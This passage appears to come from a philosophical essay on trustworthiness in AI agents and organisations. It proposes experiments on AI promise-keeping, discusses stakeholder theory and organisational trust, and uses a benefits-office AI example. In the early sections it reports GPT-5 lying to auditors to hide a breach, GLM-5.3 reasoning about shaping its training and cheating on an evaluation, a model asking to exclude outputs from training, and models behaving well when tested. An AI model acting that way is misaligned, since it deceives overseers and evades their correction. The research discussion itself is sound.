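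Suppose an AI agent may look up a patient's medicines in either the clinic's slow records or a faster but less complete database. When it has made no promise, it uses the fast database in 30 per cent of runs. The patient then asks it to promise to use the clinic's records, and it agrees. If it still uses the fast database in 30 per cent of runs, the promise did not change how often it chose that database. If the figure falls to 10 per cent, the promise had some effect, though perhaps only by reminding the agent what the patient prefers.

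A promise differs from a reminder because the person who receives a promise can cancel it. The researchers could therefore add runs in which either the patient or a stranger tells the agent that it need not keep its promise. A system that understood its commitment should go back to using the fast database about 30 per cent of the time after the patient's message, but stay near 10 per cent after the stranger's. A good imitator might manage this too, since novels and law books are full of promises. The researchers would then have to make the clinic's records slower and slower, and see whether the promise still had an effect when keeping it put the agent at risk of failing its task.

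It can also be unclear which commitment a system has broken. GPT-5 sometimes gave auditors false measurements to hide a breach of regulations. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues discuss a human parallel, an accountant who keeps a promise to her boss by lying to the auditors. A model that lies for the company using it may similarly be loyal to that company, but this gives everyone else little reassurance.

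Apollo Research also found that the goals in GPT-5's standing instructions strongly influenced how deceptive it was. This fits the view that the model plays whatever part its instructions assign. Employees also take many of their aims from their employers, but we expect an honest accountant to stay honest when she changes jobs. To test a model in the same way, researchers could give it many different jobs and look for standards it keeps in all of them.

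Researchers could also look for honesty that nobody has asked for. In another example from Nejati-Mehr and colleagues, a businessman called Connor notices that a draft contract gives him 17 per cent of his partner's profits instead of the agreed 16. Checking her side of the contract is not his job, but he points out the mistake and loses the extra money. An agent could face a similar choice if the scoring of its task contained an error in its favour. Reporting the error would lower its score, so reward-seeking could not easily explain the report unless the agent's training had rewarded such reports.

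### Reasoning about training

Some models reason about how their present conduct will affect later versions of themselves. Højmark and Newman (2026), working for Apollo Research, describe this in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. They found it while reading records of standard tests of GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download. The tests did not mention training or future models, and the researchers had not tried to elicit this reasoning.

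GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that if it misbehaved now, training might make it more likely to misbehave later. It also considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in future situations when deciding what to do. Højmark and Newman call this *update-aware reasoning*.

A model that tries to protect its goals during training resembles a person who refuses to tell a small lie because she does not want to become a liar. In Højmark and Newman's examples, the model seems to think that the goals it is protecting are the ones its developers intended. Højmark and Newman are concerned because a model with bad goals could reason the same way, behave well during training so that its goals were left unchanged, and pursue them afterwards.

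Their best guess is that the reasoning grew out of reward-seeking and elaborate thinking about how training tasks work. If so, GLM-5.3 learned to think about training because this helped it score well, and its remarks about the agent it wants to be may be a by-product. It may also be imitating the many published discussions of how training could change a model's goals.

OpenAI has reported similar reasoning in one of its internal models during training. The model sometimes avoided a behaviour because training might reinforce it, but in other cases it considered that risk and went ahead anyway. It also asked for some of its outputs to be excluded from training, or for an attempt to receive a negative reward. Simple reward-seeking doesn't easily explain a request for a negative reward, although a model might make one if it had learned that admitting its faults usually earned a high score.

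The cases in which it went ahead show that a model can express concern about its future conduct without acting on that concern. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security company Irregular found the model breaking instructions in another evaluation, where a settled concern to avoid bad habits should also have shown up. People are inconsistent too, but we would hesitate to trust a person whose scruples appeared only occasionally.

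Update-aware reasoning could also concern honesty. Suppose a model in training reaches an answer it believes is right, but the task seems to expect a different one. The model reasons that if it gave its own answer and scored badly, training would weaken its habit of saying what it believes. It could therefore protect its honesty by giving the expected answer. It appears to dismiss this thought, but still gives the expected answer.

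If the model gives the expected answer to protect its honesty, it has a somewhat sophisticated motive, though an odd one, since it is saying something it does not believe. A reward-seeking model would give the same answer because that answer scores better, and the talk of honesty could be a convenient justification. The model may also mean what it writes when it dismisses the idea, and then give the expected answer out of habit.

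Researchers could separate the first two explanations by varying what the model believes about the task. In some runs, they would tell it that graders will score the answer but that nobody will use the result for training. A model that wanted to protect its honesty from training should then say what it believes, while a model that wanted a high score should still give the expected answer. It would be difficult to make sure that the model believes what it is told.

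Knowing why a trait became common in training would help too. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. If promise-keeping spread only because it raised scores, reward-seeking would look like a more likely motive, but not a certain one, because a motive can aim at something other than what made it spread. Parental love probably spread because it helped our ancestors leave more descendants, but parents do not love their children for that reason.

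### Looking inside the model

Written reasoning is an uncertain guide to what a model is doing, so the causal standard requires evidence about its internal states. Yeo, Churina and Jaidka (2026), in *Do You Trust Me?*, looked for such states in three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They used 1,400 accounts people had written about their purchases, which readers had rated for how trustworthy they seemed. As a model processes a text, it turns the text into large sets of numbers. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether readers had rated the text as trustworthy. The best probes were right about 62 to 67 per cent of the time.

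The models therefore carry some information about how trustworthy a text seems, even before anyone trains them to judge it. That is very different from having a trustworthy motive, since a con artist can be good at telling who sounds sincere. A probe can also detect information that the model never uses.

To meet the causal standard, researchers would have to change the internal state and observe what the model does. Suppose they found a pattern that appeared whenever a model had made a promise. If weakening the pattern led the model to break promises more often, while its memory of them and its skill at the task stayed the same, that would be good evidence that the pattern helps it keep them. If the pattern affected only what the model said about promises, imitation would be the better explanation.

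### When someone is counting on the answer

On Jones's later account, a trustworthy system must treat the fact that someone is counting on it as a compelling reason, and merely knowing that fact is not enough. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* similarly distinguishes a model's ability to explain what an action would lead to from the influence of that knowledge when it acts. A model may be able to explain how a mistake would harm a patient and still give that harm little weight after many steps spent trying to get past an obstacle.

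An experiment could test for this influence with pairs of nearly identical tasks. In each pair, an invented patient is about to have a mole removed and asks an agent when to stop taking her blood-thinning tablets. The clinic's instructions give an answer on the first page, but a correction appears much later in the file. The patient ends her message by saying that she will do what the agent tells her in one version, and what the nurse tells her in the other. The medical risk is the same in both.

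The researchers record whether the agent reads far enough to find the correction. They also give it a second, separately scored task and too little time to do both thoroughly, so reading on leaves less time for that task. If the agent reads on equally often in both versions, the patient's dependence on it has made no difference.

Suppose they run 1,000 pairs. The agent reads on in both versions of 500 pairs and in neither version of 280. In 150 pairs it reads on only when the patient is relying on it, and in 70 only when she is relying on the nurse. It therefore reads on in 65 per cent of the tasks where she relies on it and 57 per cent of the others. If her last sentence made no difference, the 220 pairs with different results should split about 110 to 110. Chance would typically move each figure by only 7 or 8, so a split of 150 to 70 would be very unlikely.

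An effect of 8 percentage points would show that the agent responds to her dependence, but it would hardly show that the agent finds her dependence *compelling*. The researchers could shorten the time available and measure how much the agent lets its score on the second task fall before the effect disappears. They could also compare her dependence with a trivial request, such as a preference for short paragraphs. If both had the same effect, the agent would be giving her safety no more weight than a preference about style.

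The rival explanations could still account for the result. People write more carefully to someone who is relying on them, so a model could copy the difference from human writing. Its training may also have rewarded careful answers to users who said they were relying on it. In both cases the effect might depend on familiar phrases, so the next version of the experiment should leave those phrases out and let the agent infer the dependence, for instance from a diary showing that the nurse is away until after the operation. The experiment should also put the agent in many roles, including some in which its instructions describe it as hurried or indifferent.

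If the model's extra care persisted through all this, it would be difficult to explain as a response to a phrase or as a role the model was playing. If the care also disappeared when researchers suppressed the model's internal record of who was depending on it, they could conclude that the person's dependence was functioning as a reason for the care. Apart from competence, that is most of what Jones requires of a trustworthy person.

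## Stakeholder theory and the trustworthiness of organisations

An AI agent might treat a patient's dependence as a reason for extra care and still feel nothing for her. People already say they trust banks, airlines and hospitals, which have no feelings. The patient might trust her clinic as an organisation, and keep trusting it after every doctor she knows there has retired. If an organisation can deserve such trust, a trustee does not need feelings to be trustworthy.

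People react to firms as if they had trusted them. Clark (2024) discusses the example of Volkswagen in *The Foundations of Corporate Trustworthiness*. The company fitted cars with computers that reduced emissions during official tests but not on the road, where many cars emitted up to 40 times what it claimed. Buyers could reasonably say that Volkswagen had let them down or betrayed them, which Baier treats as a sign that they had trusted it. But Clark notes that such reactions can be misplaced, since people also feel indignant at the world in general.

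### Who has a stake in a firm

Stakeholder theory, which R. Edward Freeman set out in 1984, is a view about whom a firm's managers should serve. According to the management scholars Jones, Felps and Bigley, Freeman defined stakeholders as those who can affect, or are affected by, a firm's pursuit of its objectives. Examples are employees, customers, suppliers, shareholders and neighbouring communities.

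The main rival to stakeholder theory is the view that managers should make as much money as they can for shareholders. Phillips, in *Stakeholder Theory and Organizational Ethics*, argues that this is a moral claim too, although its defenders sometimes present it as plain business sense. Some of them say that society as a whole gains when firms pursue profit, and others say that shareholders own the firm and have a right to its earnings. Both are moral arguments, so ethics was already part of the debate before stakeholder theorists joined it.

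Stakeholder theory has a problem because a large firm affects nearly everyone. If everyone is a stakeholder, Phillips writes, the term is empty. He had proposed a solution in *Stakeholder Theory and A Principle of Fairness* (1997), using an idea from the political philosopher John Rawls. His principle applies to schemes that benefit everyone taking part and require each to contribute, but in which someone could take the benefits and leave the work to others. It holds that anyone who voluntarily accepts the benefits of such a scheme owes the other participants cooperation in proportion to the benefits accepted.

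Suppose nurses postpone their holidays during a flu epidemic so that their clinic can stay open. If the clinic accepts this and then refuses them time off in the spring, it is free-riding on their sacrifice, even if no contract covers this.

The word "voluntarily" answers an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. He imagined neighbours who set up a public-address system and take turns to entertain the street, and he denied that someone who enjoyed listening from a window owed them a day's work. The listener can hardly avoid hearing the broadcasts, but a firm usually chooses whose labour, money and goods it accepts, so the principle applies better to firms than to neighbours.

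The principle also limits to whom a firm owes fairness. Phillips calls these people and groups *normative* stakeholders. Those that matter only because they can help or harm the firm and its normative stakeholders are *derivative* stakeholders. Activists who organise a boycott may be derivative stakeholders, because the firm has accepted nothing from them. The firm may still have other duties to them and to the natural environment.

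Fairness establishes that a firm owes its stakeholders something, but not what it owes them. Phillips looks to the norms of the particular organisation for the answer, and tests those norms by whether they would stand up in a discussion among everyone they apply to. This test is reasonable when all sides can speak freely. It works worst for the people who most need a fair answer, because they depend on the firm too much to risk annoying it.

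### The argument from dependence

Greenwood and Van Buren (2010), in *Trust and Stakeholder Theory*, are mainly concerned with such people. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Stakeholders contribute to a firm or have something at stake in it, and they trust it to give them a proportionate benefit or protection from harm.
2. Because the firm has accepted their contributions, fairness obliges it to do so.
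3. The firm often has more power than a stakeholder, who then cannot force it to meet this obligation.
4. Stakeholders with little power may not have fully consented to the firm's terms, so their apparent agreement does not show that the terms are fair.
5. Therefore, these stakeholders have to rely on the firm being trustworthy.

The fourth step draws on Van Buren's earlier work, which combined Phillips's principle with the idea of consent. A cleaner in a town with one large employer may sign a contract that she would have refused if she had had any choice. Researchers call people in her position *dependent stakeholders*.

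Hardin thinks trustees are trustworthy when they want a relationship to continue. An employer who can replace a worker tomorrow has almost no interest in keeping her, so on Hardin's account she has little reason to expect the employer to be trustworthy.

A dispute over a cement plant on the Greek island of Euboea shows what dependence can be like. In *'To Hell with it'*, Kougiannou and Wallis describe a multinational company's plant about a fifth of a mile from the village of Milaki. The company had built roads and a playground and employed local people. Relations were good until 2006, when it decided to burn fuel made from household waste. Local authorities warned of extra pollution. The company tried to set up a committee to review emissions, but never invited the local environmental society to join. The government approved the plan in 2009, and the society, the village council and a citizens'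 association appealed. In 2013 county officials twice revoked a licence to burn the fuel, and the company appealed each time. By January 2014 the final hearing had no date.

The villagers could therefore rely on the courts as well as on the company's trustworthiness, though the courts were slow and expensive. Greenwood (2006), in *Trust and the organisation-stakeholder relationship*, allows for this by proposing that formal mechanisms can strengthen trust or substitute for it, and that trust should not be unconditional. The fifth step of the argument is too strong if it means that trustworthiness is a dependent stakeholder's only protection. It is more plausible if it means that stakeholders depend on trustworthiness for the protection that contracts, unions, inspectors and courts can't provide, which for some people is most of their protection.

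The conclusion is also about what dependent stakeholders *have* to do, and relying on an organisation out of necessity does not amount to trusting it. A villager may rely on the plant's filters because she cannot afford to move, and still distrust its managers.

Greenwood and Van Buren add that trustworthiness makes a firm more likely to meet its existing ethical obligations but does not create new ones. A cement company owes its neighbours clean air whether or not it is trustworthy, and villagers can complain about its pollution without showing that it ever seemed trustworthy. In an earlier paper, Greenwood holds that trust implies a fiduciary duty, which is a duty to look after someone else's interests. The two claims are compatible, because a person who trusts a firm may give it a new duty even though the firm does not acquire one by being trustworthy.

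Kelp and Simion hold that trustworthiness is a disposition to meet one's obligations. If they are right, it is unsurprising that trustworthy firms tend to treat weak stakeholders fairly. It is much harder to say what makes a firm trustworthy, or how a cleaner or a villager could tell whether it is.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Management researchers usually answer with a model that Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman published in 1995. As Kougiannou and Wallis summarise it, people judge a party's trustworthiness by three things, and a lack of any one of them weakens trust:

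- **Ability:** the skills and competence to perform reliably.
- **Benevolence:** attachment to the trustor and concern for them.
- **Integrity:** adherence to principles that the trustor finds acceptable.

A patient would judge that her clinic had ability if it diagnosed moles correctly, benevolence if it cared about her wellbeing, and integrity if it kept to rules she could accept, such as never hiding a mistake. These criteria resemble O'Neill's three tests, but they include a motive, benevolence.

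In *What Matters to Whom?*, Pirson and Malhotra (2007) tested whether different stakeholders base their trust in an organisation on the same qualities. They surveyed 1,298 people (601 customers, 423 employees, 141 suppliers and 133 investors) connected with a Swiss manufacturer, a German logistics company, a European branch of a consulting firm and a Swiss public university. Respondents rated the organisation on benevolence, integrity, competence, reliability, transparency and identification (the sense of sharing its values). Their answers about competence fell into two groups, management and technical quality. Pirson and Malhotra then calculated how strongly each rating was associated with trust, holding the other ratings constant.

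| Rating | Employees | Customers | Suppliers | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Identification | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Benevolence | 0.10 | 0.13 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Reliability | 0.22 | 0.13 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Managerial competence | 0.16 | No clear effect | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Technical competence | No clear effect | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
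| Transparency | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The figure of 0.36 means that, among employees, trust was 0.36 standard deviations higher for each additional standard deviation in the rating for identification. As Pirson and Malhotra had predicted, employees cared about good management and customers about good products. The researchers had also expected benevolence to matter only to employees and customers, who usually deal with an organisation more often than suppliers and investors do.

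The study cannot show that suppliers and investors care less about benevolence than employees and customers do, because it included too few suppliers and investors to give precise estimates. A rough calculation from the reported probabilities gives ranges that reach about 0.2 for both suppliers and investors, which is higher than the figures for employees and customers.

The researchers had expected transparency to matter to people with little contact with an organisation, and were surprised that it didn't. They suggest that someone who already believes an organisation is honest and competent may no longer need it to be open. The result is consistent with O'Neill's view, since she doubts that publishing more information builds trust.

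The published version, *Foundations of Organizational Trust*, drops reliability as a separate dimension and distinguishes deep relationships from shallow ones. According to a later summary by the management scholar Bret Crane, it found that integrity mattered only in shallow relationships. In the working paper, integrity mattered to all four groups, so its importance to people close to an organisation seems to depend on how the researchers analysed the data.

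The study's larger gap, for Greenwood and Van Buren's argument, is that it did not include local communities or measure how much power anyone had. In an excerpt from their book *Public Trust in Business* that the Darden School of Business published, Harris, Moriarty and Wicks propose that communities care much more about a firm's goodwill than its competence, while shareholders care much more about its competence. This is a proposal, not a finding, but it fits the dispute at Milaki, where nobody seems to have doubted that the company could make cement.

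The study also measured perceptions. Pirson and Malhotra combined responses to two statements, "The organization is trustworthy" and "I trust the organization", into a single score for trust. Someone who trusts a firm will normally agree with both, even if the firm is cheating her. Managers can learn from the results what makes an organisation seem trustworthy to its customers, but a stakeholder who depends on the organisation needs to know whether it is trustworthy.

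### Watching how a firm treats other people

Crane, in *Revisiting Who, When and Why Stakeholders Matter*, argues that a firm's conduct towards one group helps other groups judge whether to trust it. When Siemens revealed that hundreds of employees had paid bribes to win contracts, it lost the trust of shareholders, staff, the government and the German public. Treating one group well can also build trust among others, and Crane thinks employees are especially important because they deal with every other group.

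Crane offers this as a theory and does not test it. It also needs a qualification, because dependent stakeholders can learn most from how a firm treats other dependent stakeholders. Suppose half of all firms try to treat everybody fairly, while the other half are fair only when that is profitable. Both kinds look after their biggest customers, so a villager who sees a firm do this learns nothing about which kind it is. But suppose 90 per cent of the fair firms, and only 30 per cent of the others, pay their night cleaners properly. If she learns that a firm does, the chance that it is a fair one rises from 50 per cent to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75 per cent.

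Firms know that people are watching, so their motives are often unclear. Crane gives the example of Nike, which improved bad conditions in factories that made its products, perhaps out of concern for the workers and perhaps to protect itself. He therefore thinks that firms should act before a court or regulator makes them. He praises the toy company Mattel, which recalled toys with lead paint and urged parents to stop children playing with them. Three quarters of American consumers approved. But a company that expects a scandal has a selfish reason to act early, so acting voluntarily is only modest evidence of benevolence. Volkswagen's cars limited their emissions during official tests, and an AI model might similarly behave well if it recognised that it was being tested.

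Crane thinks firms should show ability, benevolence and integrity to everyone. He disagrees with the advice to show each group the quality it cares about most, because several groups may see the same action, and a firm that presents itself differently to each will look insincere.

### Members and procedures

When people call a firm benevolent or honest, they may simply mean that the people in it are. On this *member-based* view, a clinic is trustworthy if its doctors, nurses and managers are. On a *procedure-based* view, its trustworthiness depends on how it gathers information, reaches decisions and gets people to carry them out.

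The member-based view has difficulty with organisations that treat some people badly even though all their members are decent. Kelp and Simion describe a clinic that kept night workers waiting longest, although its staff were kind and wished them no harm.

A group's decisions can also differ from what most of its members think. Suppose a clinic finds a problem with an old camera. Its rules require it to recall patients if the camera was faulty and the fault could have hidden a melanoma. The three board members disagree.

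| Board member | Was the camera faulty? | Could the fault hide a melanoma? | Should the clinic recall patients? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beth | Yes | No | No |
| Carol | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the last question, the clinic does nothing. If it votes on the first two and acts on the answers, the clinic recalls the patients, although only Amir thinks it should. The members are equally honest and careful under either procedure, but the patients get a second examination only under the second. Christian List and Philip Pettit use cases of this kind, known as discursive dilemmas, to argue that groups can have judgements of their own.

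Clark develops a procedure-based account in more detail, starting with cases where one person invites another to rely on her. If I offer you a reason to do something, I take some responsibility for the reason being a good one. My own reliability is one such reason, and I can usually control it, so if I invite you to plan around it, I become obliged to be reliable. Clark regards this obligation as practical, not moral, though moral reasons can override it. A trustee is trustworthy if it is competent to meet such obligations, would meet them even without any further reason to, and takes care not to invite reliance that it cannot honour.

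To do this, an organisation needs to be aware of its effects on others, to recognise and reason about its obligations, and to control what it does. Clark argues that it can have these capacities without a mind like ours. His example is three friends who sell art at craft fairs. Alan runs the stall, Barbara keeps the accounts and Cheryl paints. If Alan records the subject of every painting he sells and Barbara adds up the totals each month, the organisation is gathering information that neither of them collects alone. If they set aside time at a meeting to consider it, the organisation is paying attention to it. An organisation is aware of something, in Clark's minimal sense, if it has some internal way of bringing that thing to its own attention, such as a channel for whistleblowers.

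An organisation can even have values that its members do not share. Suppose a teacher tells her pupils that knowledge is valuable for its own sake because her school requires it, although she would dismiss the idea outside work. She is then acting on the school's reason rather than her own.

London's Metropolitan Police illustrates how an organisation can fail. It publicised a strategy to reduce violence against women and girls without funding it properly, and left the officers investigating domestic abuse with unmanageable caseloads. Londoners' trust in the force fell from 89 per cent in 2016 to 66 per cent in 2022. The officers on those cases may well have been conscientious, but the force invited people to rely on it for more than it could do. Doing so would also count as untrustworthy on Hawley's account.

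### Whether a firm can be benevolent

Firms literally have ability, since an airline can do many things that none of its employees could do alone. They can literally have integrity too, if integrity means keeping to principles. When the news agency Reuters needed money in 1941, its owners required new shareholders to accept a set of principles, including that nobody should interfere with its independence or freedom from bias. When Reuters sold shares to the public in 1984, it gave a separate company power to limit any one owner to 15 per cent. Clark treats these rules as a way of committing future owners and staff to the firm's values.

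Principles of this kind are only as secure as the rules for changing them. In 2008 Reuters merged with the Thomson Corporation under financial pressure, and its trustees let one owner exceed the limit on ownership. Unions representing its journalists cited the principles when they opposed the deal, but they lost. Thomson Reuters adopted a modified version of the principles. People also give up principles under pressure, but an organisation can do so through a change of ownership, which a person usually cannot.

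Benevolence is harder to ascribe to a firm. If it includes a feeling of attachment, as Mayer and his colleagues seem to say, no firm has it. A kind nurse has it, but her kindness counts as the clinic's only to the extent that the clinic lets her act on it. If the clinic gives her four minutes with each patient, patients may conclude that the clinic doesn't care about them, even though she does.

In a less demanding sense, a firm is benevolent if it gives people's interests weight in its decisions for their own sake. Jones and colleagues can be read this way when they place firms on a scale of "stakeholder cultures", from purely self-interested to fully concerned with others. A clinic could instruct its staff to phone frightened patients the same day, pay for the extra hours, and keep doing so even if it brought in no new business. A bored receptionist making the calls would be acting on the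 clinic's concern, as Diane acts on her school's. The clinic would still be taking account of its patients, though those who learned that she was bored might feel that something was missing.

Businesses find even this difficult because they cannot survive unless they earn more than they spend. Clark describes three ways money can distort a firm's reasoning. Managers may consider financial reasons out of habit and overlook others, a firm close to collapse may let money outweigh everything else, and a firm may adopt profit as its only value. He thinks firms can avoid all three, for instance by making staff consider other reasons, but he also thinks many large businesses are not trustworthy at present.

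Clark's account leaves some dependent stakeholders with little protection. If the cement company never invited the villagers of Milaki to rely on it for clean air, it is unclear what obligation Clark's principle would give it. Phillips's principle would give the company an obligation if it accepted something from the village, such as labour or tolerance of lorries. The two principles together cover more people than either does alone, because Clark bases obligations on what a firm offers, while Phillips bases them on what it accepts.

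### How far firms resemble machines

If a firm can be trustworthy, trustworthiness does not always require feelings. Ryan says that nothing can matter to an AI system because it has no feelings, and recommends asking instead whether the organisations behind it are trustworthy. This position is awkward because nothing matters to an organisation in that sense either.

Ryan could reply that organisations are trustworthy through their members, who do have feelings. He would then have to explain why the clinic neglects night workers despite its kind staff. He could say that a trustworthy organisation needs good procedures as well as good members. That position is sensible, and it blocks any quick argument that machines can be trustworthy because firms can.

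The parallel is closer on the procedure-based view. Clark's minimal definitions of attention and awareness are not limited to people. The program that sorts photographs of moles still doesn't meet them, because it cannot consider how its answers affect people or what it has led them to expect. An AI agent that handles a clinic's appointments might consider both. It could notice that a patient has planned an operation around a date it gave her, and look for another solution before moving the date. Researchers would need to test whether it does so consistently, and whether it still does when keeping the date has serious drawbacks.

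Suppose a company gradually replaces a clinic's staff with AI agents, which take over appointments, then complaints, then purchasing and finally the seats on the board. Each agent follows the same rules as the person it replaced, and patients receive the same treatment. Someone who thinks that only procedures matter should say that the clinic is as trustworthy as before, while those who think that its members matter will say that it became less so at some point, perhaps when the last person who could feel ashamed of a mistake left.

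Clark's account does not clearly support the first answer. He holds that an organisation exists because its members have offered one another their reliability in following its procedures, and so have obligations to one another. He allows that some members may obey only for pay or out of fear, but if no member recognised any obligation, nothing would hold the organisation together in the way he describes. The AI agents would therefore have to recognise such obligations themselves for the clinic to be an organisation rather than a complicated piece of equipment. Clark shows only that a *trustee* can do without feelings of its own, and it may still need someone who understands what an obligation is.

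Firms can also answer for what they do. If a clinic misses a melanoma, it can pay compensation from its own funds, and its staff can explain the decision to the patient, admit that it was wrong and change the rule that led to it. A law could require insurance for every AI system so that victims of its mistakes also received money, but it is harder to replace a person who understands that the patient has a complaint against her.

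However, an organisation can be made up of people without any of them answering for what it does. In a large organisation, each person can say that she followed the procedure. Junior staff may also see a failure that the procedure misses but be unable to get anyone to listen. Clark reports that decision-makers at Metropolitan Police headquarters increasingly disregarded the insights of officers who worked closest to the public.

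Members who notice problems outside their own roles give a firm a protection that a single AI system lacks. Many copies of one system may lack it too, since they are likely to miss the same problems. In a clinic that uses AI to sort photographs, for example, a nurse may notice that the system keeps missing melanomas on dark skin, although nobody has asked her to check. The clinic's trustworthiness then depends partly on how the board responds when she reports this.

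## Trusting an AI system and trusting the company behind it

A clinic whose AI system keeps missing melanomas on dark skin can stop using the system, but usually only the company that built it can fix it. A patient who says she trusts the system might be trusting the software, the clinic, the developer or some combination. The difference matters because, after a mistake, the clinic and the developer may each blame the other or the software.

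### A benefits office and its bought-in model

Suppose a public benefits office buys access to a language model to help assess disability claims. The model reads each claimant's form and medical letters and marks the claim as "supported" or "doubtful", and a caseworker then decides. One claimant has a condition that varies from day to day. Her doctor writes that she can walk 200 metres on a good day. The model treats this as a distance she can walk every day and marks her claim as doubtful. The caseworker then refuses the claim.

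Who let her down depends on facts she cannot see, and she gets the same letter of refusal whoever was at fault. The developer may have known from its own tests that the model misreads letters about variable conditions, and kept quiet to win the contract. Or it may have given a clear warning that the office ignored. The office may have told caseworkers to check every doubtful claim but allowed them only three minutes for each, or this caseworker may have had plenty of time and not bothered to check.

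Suppose an office receives 7,000 valid claims a year. If the model marks 4 per cent of them as doubtful, 280 people depend on a caseworker to notice the mistake. Careful caseworkers who catch nine in ten of these mistakes would wrongly refuse 28 people, while hurried ones who catch half would wrongly refuse 140. Even if the model made half as many mistakes, hurried caseworkers would wrongly refuse 70. Giving caseworkers more time would therefore protect claimants better here than buying the better model. But more time may not be enough. In *The trustification of AI*, Bareis cites research in which human oversight failed to correct people's overconfidence in a corrupted algorithm.

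### Trust in the people behind the system

Sutrop (2019), in *Should We Trust Artificial Intelligence?*, criticises the European guidelines for ignoring the difference between trust and reliance. She would allow direct trust in a sufficiently human-like AI, but she thinks talk of trusting AI is really about the people and institutions that develop, deploy and use it. On this view, the claimant relies on the model and trusts or distrusts the office and the developer.

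*(E)-Trust and Its Function* gives a reason for directing trust this way. Trust helps people cope with being vulnerable because trustees respond to it. Justice Everywhere's *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* gives the example of Google Maps sending someone the wrong way. Blaming a friend for bad directions may make the friend more careful next time, but blaming Google Maps does not change its routes. The argument in *(E)-Trust and Its Function* covers only narrow AI. A language model might reassess a claim if someone explained that the condition varied, but that correction might affect only one claim, whereas the office could change how it treats everybody.

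There is some evidence that people already think about trust this way. For *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*, Vereschak (2024) interviewed people who build AI systems and people subject to decisions made with those systems. Their trust depended more on the humans involved than on the system's features.

Users rarely know who made a system, which is a difficulty for Sutrop. In *Trust in medical artificial intelligence*, Nickel (2022) answers it with the example of someone quarantined at home who comes to trust whoever delivers parcels to the building, without seeing them or knowing how many there are. He thinks it matters more that judging a system differs from judging its makers, since the makers' character doesn't determine whether the system is good. A caseworker might find a model's work excellent and consider its developer unscrupulous. Sutrop could reply that the caseworker relies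 on the model and distrusts the developer, which is a good description of the caseworker's attitude.

### Giving a system discretion

Nickel gives the system itself a larger role. On his account, a user trusts an AI application when she is disposed to let it answer questions that matter in practice, because she predicts that it will answer them well and thinks that it ought to. He calls this giving it *discretionary authority*. Discretion, an idea he takes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, is the authority to answer a question that no rule settles in advance. The benefits rules might require that a claimant cannot "regularly" walk 200 metres, but not specify how many good days would disqualify someone. The caseworker used to judge this himself, and he hands over part of that discretion if he now accepts the model's answer.

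In Nickel's terms, the model is the object of a moral obligation but does not bear it. The obligation falls on the people who built and deployed the model, who have to make sure that it does its job without undermining values such as fairness. The caseworker has never met them, but he trusts them through the application. Their obligation is stronger because they invited his trust, for instance with an interface that presents each answer confidently.

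Nickel proposes four questions for deciding whether such trust is sound.

- **What question does the user let the system answer?** Here it is whether the medical evidence supports a claim.
- **Are there good reasons for letting it do so?** It might make fewer mistakes than caseworkers, or treat similar claims more consistently.
- **Does the user have access to those reasons?** Nickel considers trust unsound if a system has a second use that its users do not know about and would not endorse, such as helping managers to compare their performance.
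- **Does the system's authority have proper limits?** The office would exceed them if it started using the "doubtful" marks to select people for fraud investigations.

Durán and Pozzi object that Nickel does not make clear who or what is being trusted, since the designers are ultimately responsible for everything. Nickel leaves this open deliberately, and the caseworker can use the four questions either way. The claimant is a greater problem for his account. Nickel argues that designers owe their obligation to the user whose discretion the system has taken over, but the claimant had no discretion to give and may not know that the model exists. He also mentions a duty of care towards patients, but his account explains what designers owe to users much better than what they owe to the people whom users assess.

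### What developers cannot foresee

Sutrop and Nickel both expect a lot of developers, who may object that they could not have known what their model would do. Durán and Pozzi raise this objection against Sutrop, arguing that engineers cannot always foresee how a system that learns will behave. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), in *Ethical risk for AI*, agree that developers control the training data but cannot predict the outputs. It seems unfair to hold people responsible for what they do not control.

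Lewis, Marsh and Pitt mock companies that say they built a system but "then it learned stuff". A developer can often predict how frequently a kind of mistake will occur, even if it cannot predict any single output. It cannot know that the model will misread this claimant's letter, but it can test the model on 1,000 letters about variable conditions and find that it misreads 40. Fire insurers likewise set their prices without knowing which houses will burn. As Douglas and colleagues point out, developers also control how they reduce a system's risks and can restrict the decisions it may make. This developer could stop the model from marking any claim whose letters mention good and bad days, and send those claims straight to a caseworker.

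Douglas and colleagues also distinguish being accountable from being blameworthy. A developer owes people an explanation when its system harms them, but deserves blame only if it could reasonably have foreseen the problem and failed to take effective steps against it. A mistake that no sensible test would have revealed may therefore be nobody's fault, but the claimant should still get an explanation and a new decision.

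However, ignorance does not always excuse a developer. On Hawley's account, trustworthy people avoid commitments they cannot keep. A developer makes such a commitment when it sells a model as fit for assessing disability claims without knowing how the model handles them.

Developers often cannot fully explain why a model produced a particular output. The claimant mainly needs a reason she can dispute, and the caseworker can give her one by citing the rule he applied and the sentence he relied on in her doctor's letter. If he can justify the refusal only by pointing to the model's mark, he should not refuse the claim.

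### People who did not choose the model

Douglas and colleagues ask who decides about a risk, who benefits from it and who is exposed to it. The office decides to use the model and benefits by saving staff time. The claimant may benefit from a quicker decision, but she bears most of the risk of a wrong one. The office therefore has less reason to reduce that risk than it would if its own managers bore it.

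Douglas and colleagues compare the passengers of a self-driving taxi with other people on the road. Passengers depend on the developer but have chosen to ride, while other road users have made no such choice and can do little to keep the cars off their streets except campaign for a ban. The paper describes these road users as subject to *domination*, meaning that someone has power over them that effective, publicly known rules do not sufficiently constrain. The claimant is in a similar position. She is also a dependent stakeholder, and she has even fewer options than most customers because no other office pays the same benefit.

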